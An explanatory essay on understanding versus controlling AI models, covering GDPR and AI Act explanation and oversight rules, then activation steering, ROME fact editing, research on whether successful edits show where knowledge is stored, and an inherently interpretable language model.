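European data protection law gives people separate rights to information and to control. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Where a contract or the person's consent allows such a decision, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Orgad and colleagues mention Article 22 as an example of interpretability requirements in regulation, but the safeguards it lists give a person some control over a single decision and don't include a right to have the model changed.

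The EU's Court of Justice explained how the two articles fit together in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The explanation was meant to let her use her rights under Article 22, so the Court treated understanding as a means to control rather than as control itself.

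A company therefore can't necessarily satisfy Article 15 by handing over a rule-based model's list of 2,000 rules. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. Interventionists count this kind of information as an explanation, and a company could provide it without publishing the model.

The EU's AI Act makes a similar division in its rules for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can disregard, override or reverse an output and stop the system, and who can also understand its capacities and limits and interpret its output. Oversight under the Act therefore requires some understanding of the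 system as well as the power to intervene, so an opaque system with a stop button would not be enough, nor would a public rule list whose decisions nobody could override.

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply to systems such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Some rule-based systems may never fall under these articles, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A rule list that an algorithm learned from data is more likely to qualify as AI, even if its wording is identical to that of a list written by people. The GDPR makes no such distinction, so a person can ask for the logic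 behind an automated decision whether an expert or an algorithm wrote the rules.

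## What steering and editing neural networks show about control and understanding

Researchers can make a language model write about yoga, or complete "Paris is located in" with "England", although the model contains no readable rules. But controlling a model this way is usually not good evidence of understanding how it works, according to several experiments that have tested this since 2023.

### Adding a direction to the activations

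A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer of the network, every token has a list of numbers called activations, which the next layer uses. Steering changes these numbers while the model runs. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, describe a simple way to do it, called difference in means:

1. Collect texts that express a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and texts that don't.
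2. Run the model on both groups and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations of each group, and subtract the second average from the first.
4. Scale the result to length 1 and call it w.
5. While the model writes an answer, replace each list of activations h at that layer with h + αw.

The number α sets the strength. Unlike the α in DeepCTRL, it acts on a network that never practised with it in training.

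Suppose each list had only three numbers, and the two averages were (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) and (0.3, 1.0, 0.5). Their difference is (0.6, −0.8, 0), which already has length 1. With α = 2, steering changes the activations from (0.1, 0.4, 0.7) to (1.3, −1.2, 0.7). Real lists can have thousands of numbers, and the researcher doesn't need to know what any of them stands for.

### Rewriting a fact in the weights

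Steering has an effect only while the researcher is adding w, but fact editing lasts because it changes the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) tests a well-known editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), on two language models.

ROME treats one matrix of weights, W, as a lookup table. When the model reads "Paris", the layer computes a list of numbers k, the key. Multiplying k by W gives another list v, the value, which later layers use to complete the sentence. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) sets out the steps of an edit. To replace "France" with "England", the researcher records the key k* for "Paris". A search by small adjustments then finds a value v* that makes the model answer "England". Finally, the researcher adds a matrix Δ to W so that

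(W + Δ)k* ≈ v*.

The simplest matrix that does this is

Δ = (v* − Wk*)k*ᵀ ÷ (k*ᵀk*).

The edit changes the value for any other key k by (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀk) ÷ (k*ᵀk*). If k is at right angles to k*, its value stays the same. But if the key for "Marseille" equals half the key for "Paris" plus a vector at right angles to it, Marseille's value gets half the change, and the model may start to place Marseille in England too. ROME reduces such side effects by using statistics about the keys of many other subjects. *SUIT* (2025) describes later methods, such as AlphaEdit, as adding a step to protect the model's existing knowledge.

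Side effects can be severe. When Meng and colleagues simply retrained the model GPT-J on each new fact, it always learned the fact but then got nearly 90% of prompts about similar subjects wrong.

### Whether a successful edit shows where a fact is stored

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit. For example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3% as the completion of "The Space Needle is in the city of". When they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.1%. They then copy the original activations back into a few layers at a time. Wherever this restores the probability of "Seattle", the activations must carry information about the answer.

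On average across many facts, editing worked best in roughly the places that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they accurately understood where and how the model stores facts.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing results for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, could already complete. They traced each fact, edited it with ROME at nine different layers, and measured how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability each edit achieved.

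At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

One likely reason is that the average edit achieved more than 96% of the possible gain at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But this undermines the original inference just as much, because researchers could overwrite a fact at layers where tracing had found little sign of it. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override information the model gathers in others. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where knowing the location ought to help, and tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

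They think tracing still shows where information travels through the model, which is a different question from where to intervene. They also caution that they used short English prompts and two fairly small models.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) reports a similar result for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. The model has 1,024 attention heads, which pass information between tokens. Wang and Veitch steered the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. This improved the model's answers far more than steering 16 random heads did (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which looks like strong evidence that those 16 heads encode truthfulness.

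Wang and Veitch then looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads, instead of using a direction computed from averages. With these better edits, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the result of training across all the heads. When they edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time, five worked just as well, and none of the five was good at separating true answers from false ones.

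An edit to the chosen heads would therefore probably have succeeded whether or not they encoded truthfulness, so its success is almost no evidence that they did. The experiment covers one behaviour in one model, and truthfulness might be unusually easy to change from many places. But it shows that a convincing claim would need a comparison with the best edits elsewhere in the network.

### Steering compared with simply asking

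Wu and colleagues compared ways of controlling two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, with about two and nine billion parameters. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each model, and generated 144 training examples per concept. They then tested whether each method could detect a concept in text and whether it could make the model express that concept while answering an unrelated request.

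Another language model gave each steered answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, following the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every line but ignores the request scores zero. The detection score is roughly the chance that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

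| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen from labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A linear probe is a simple classifier that finds the direction in the activations that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. People or language models then name these features. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction jointly for detection and steering.

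Prompting, which here means putting an instruction about the concept before the request, gave the most control of any method they tested. It requires no knowledge of the model's activations at all. (It does depend on the model following instructions, and Wu and colleagues note that people can get around prompts.)

The probe, by contrast, detected concepts about as well as any other method, but adding its direction to the activations hardly steered the model. Choosing a better feature from the sparse autoencoder likewise raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 without improving steering. Researchers can therefore know which direction indicates a concept without being able to use it to steer the model toward that concept. Detection is only a small part of understanding, though, so these results don't show that someone could understand a whole network and still be unable to control it.

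The benchmark may have underrated sparse autoencoders. Wu and colleagues partly blame the score on poor automatic labels. Jørgensen and Hansen report in *Steering LLMs?* (2026) that better selection and labelling bring sparse autoencoder features close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a form of retraining that takes little compute. LoRA did worse than prompting at all four layers.

Newer work also shows that a feature can detect a concept without reliably steering the model toward it. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched a sparse autoencoder for features that represent a given concept. Many of the features they submitted for Portuguese clearly separated Portuguese texts from other texts, but only a small fraction reliably made the model answer in Portuguese.

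Bhalla and colleagues tested explanations by editing them, using four models, ten simple topics such as coffee, chess and yoga, and 210 open-ended prompts, including "What is your favorite dad joke?" One of their methods, the logit lens, translates activations into a score for each word in the model's vocabulary. They raised the score for "coffee" above all the others, translated the scores back into activations and let the model continue. They counted the edit as a success if the word appeared in the next 30 tokens. A language model also rated whether the text was still coherent, and its ratings agreed fairly well with human readers' ratings.

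The logit lens and the tuned lens, a refinement of it, did best among the interpretability methods. The logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%, while the text stayed about as coherent as usual. Probes had identified every topic with 100% accuracy on test data, yet they needed much larger edits to have a reasonable effect. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned accidental patterns in the examples. Some sparse autoencoder features had misleading names, so strengthening "references to coffee" sometimes produced text about beans. Stronger edits made every method produce repetitive nonsense, and no method did as well as prompting.

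Sparse autoencoders and the two lenses pushed the activations in nearly perpendicular directions, even when all of them succeeded. So someone who makes a model mention yoga by one method has found one of several ways to do it, which may not be how the model normally comes to mention yoga.

*Bridging the Gap Between Understanding and Control*, the Digital Data Design Institute's summary of this work, calls interpretability and control "two sides of the same coin". That phrase fits the paper's goal better than its results, because the method that gave the most control offered no explanation.

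### A handle is not a representation

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain why steering supports weaker conclusions than researchers often draw from it. They use a ladder of causal questions devised by Judea Pearl, and apply it to a model that refuses harmful requests:

- *Association*: do certain activations go together with refusal? If so, someone can predict refusal from them, but the model may not use them.
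- *Intervention*: does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? If so, they affect refusal under the conditions tested, but other parts may do so as well.
- *Counterfactual*: for one harmful request that the model did answer, would a particular change have made it refuse? An answer concerns that case, and extending it to others requires a model of how the parts depend on one another.

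Steering belongs on the second rung. If adding αv to the activations makes refusal more frequent as α grows, then v is what Joshi and colleagues call a "control handle". Saying that the model represents refusal by v makes the further claim that v corresponds to something in the model that normally determines whether it refuses. But v might mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that plays no part in the model's ordinary processing.

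A steering vector that changes a model's behaviour might be one of many that would have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five traits in two models and found that vectors pointing in clearly different directions had indistinguishable effects on behaviour. The paper calls this limitation "representational, not functional" because steering still worked.

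To support the stronger claim, Joshi and colleagues ask for further tests:

- *Transfer*: does the same direction work on kinds of text that played no part in finding it?
- *Specificity*: does the effect depend on a narrow, identifiable part of the activations?
- *Composition*: when researchers change v together with other parts of the model, is the result what a causal account of those parts predicts?

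Someone who claims to have found *the* mechanism for a behaviour also wants to know whether the behaviour stops without it and whether another mechanism could produce the same behaviour.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), on models that control robots, proposes a stricter test than whether the output changes. A feature counts as steerable only if setting it to a value makes the model respond as it would to real inputs with that value. For example, setting a feature that represents task progress to "half" should make the robot act as it does when the task is half complete. A direction that makes a model repeat the word "yoga" would fail this test.

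*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) proposes six measures, including whether an intervention's effect can be reversed, how the effect grows with the intervention's strength, what else changes, and whether the intervention works on new inputs. Good results on all six would show that somebody had found an excellent way to control the model, but would not rule out a quite different way that worked equally well.

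Joshi and colleagues argue that an interpretability method's success on well-chosen practical tasks may not carry over to new conditions, and cite edited facts that revert when somebody rephrases the question. They are responding to Nanda and others, who they say would judge interpretability research by its success on such tasks, a version of the view that a method that works needs no theory. Control without understanding is enough for a user who only wants shorter answers, because he will notice if steering stops working, but a company that relies on steering to prevent dangerous answers may not notice in time.

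In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with their evidence. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports, though that figure depends on a strict reading of words such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, also treats steering as evidence that a direction influences behaviour but denies that this alone explains the mechanism.

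### A language model designed for both

Perhaps these experiments show control without understanding, or the reverse, because nobody built the networks to offer both. ReFT-r1 is weak evidence for this, since training one direction for both detection and steering produced good detection and the best steering among the methods in the table that edit activations. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply the idea of training for both to a whole language model. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, to pass its predictions through named concepts.

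They first needed the concepts. Their labelling system, Atlas, gathered tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens of text. The network then learned to predict these concepts as well as the text itself. Just before the step that chooses words, a concept module expresses the network's activations as a sum of concept directions and a remainder. The score for a possible next word y is therefore an exact sum:

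score(y) = Σᵢ (strength of concept i) × (effect of concept i on y) + (contribution of the remainder).

Suppose "medicine" has a strength of 2 and adds 0.5 per unit to the score for "dose", so it contributes exactly 1 to that score. If a user sets the strength to zero and changes nothing else, the score falls by 1, and "dose" becomes about 2.7 times less likely relative to any word that "medicine" doesn't affect. The user changes the same number that explains the prediction, so attribution and steering must refer to the same direction, which they didn't with probes.

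Madsen and colleagues trained models of various sizes with and without the concept module, using amounts of computation that differed by up to a factor of about a thousand. They report that the module made the models slightly worse, by an amount that did not grow with scale, while measures of interpretability improved with scale. Larger models, for instance, predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation.

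These are the best results so far for the view that people can build understanding and control into a language model together. But the developers chose the measures and did all the measuring themselves, and the comparison was with models far smaller than the leading ones. They project that the module will take up less than 1% of the parameters in the largest models, down from 4% in Steerling-8B.

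The exact sum also covers only the last step. The layers below compute the strength of "medicine" in the usual unreadable way, so a user can see that the concept raised the score for "dose" but not why the network found the concept in the text. Someone still has to check that the concept labeled "medicine" corresponds to medicine, as Wentworth would insist. The sum also applies to only one word choice, and a different word early in an answer can change everything that follows. Steerling-8B is therefore more transparent than an ordinary language model but less transparent than a short rule list.

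### The same edits on written rules

When an official lowers the age limit in rule 1 of the Broward County arrest list and the predictions change as intended, she learns little about how the list works, because the rules are written down and she could read them beforehand. The change does confirm that the court's software uses the published list, since editing a description of some other model would not affect the predictions.

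Now suppose she can't see the rules but can add one at the top. She wants "no arrest" for a 30-year-old man with five priors, so she adds a rule that predicts this for anyone of that age with that record. The edit works, but it would have worked whichever rule had produced the original "arrest" prediction (here, rule 3), much as Hase and colleagues could overwrite a fact at almost any layer. When an edit can override every other part of a model, its success isn't evidence about which part produced the original output.

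Removing parts can mislead her too. If she deleted rule 1 and a man of 19 with five priors still got "arrest", she might conclude that rule 1 had never decided his case, because she couldn't see that rule 3 was now producing the result. Joshi and colleagues warn of the same problem in networks, where another pathway may produce the behaviour that a researcher attributes to one component.

With three hidden rules, the official could solve the problem by trying all eight combinations of rules to keep or delete. Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads have 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations, or more than 10³⁰⁸, so nobody can test a network that way. A secret list of 500 rules would also have too many combinations to try, 2⁵⁰⁰, even though every rule might be simple. The official has an advantage with the published list because she can read it, and she would lose most of that advantage if the same rules were secret.

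Users of Steerling-8B have part of this advantage. For the last step, they can calculate how suppressing a concept will change a word's score before they try it, as the official can work out the effect of an edit on paper. For the layers below, they have to change something, watch the result and ask whether a change somewhere else would have done the same, as Wang and Veitch did.
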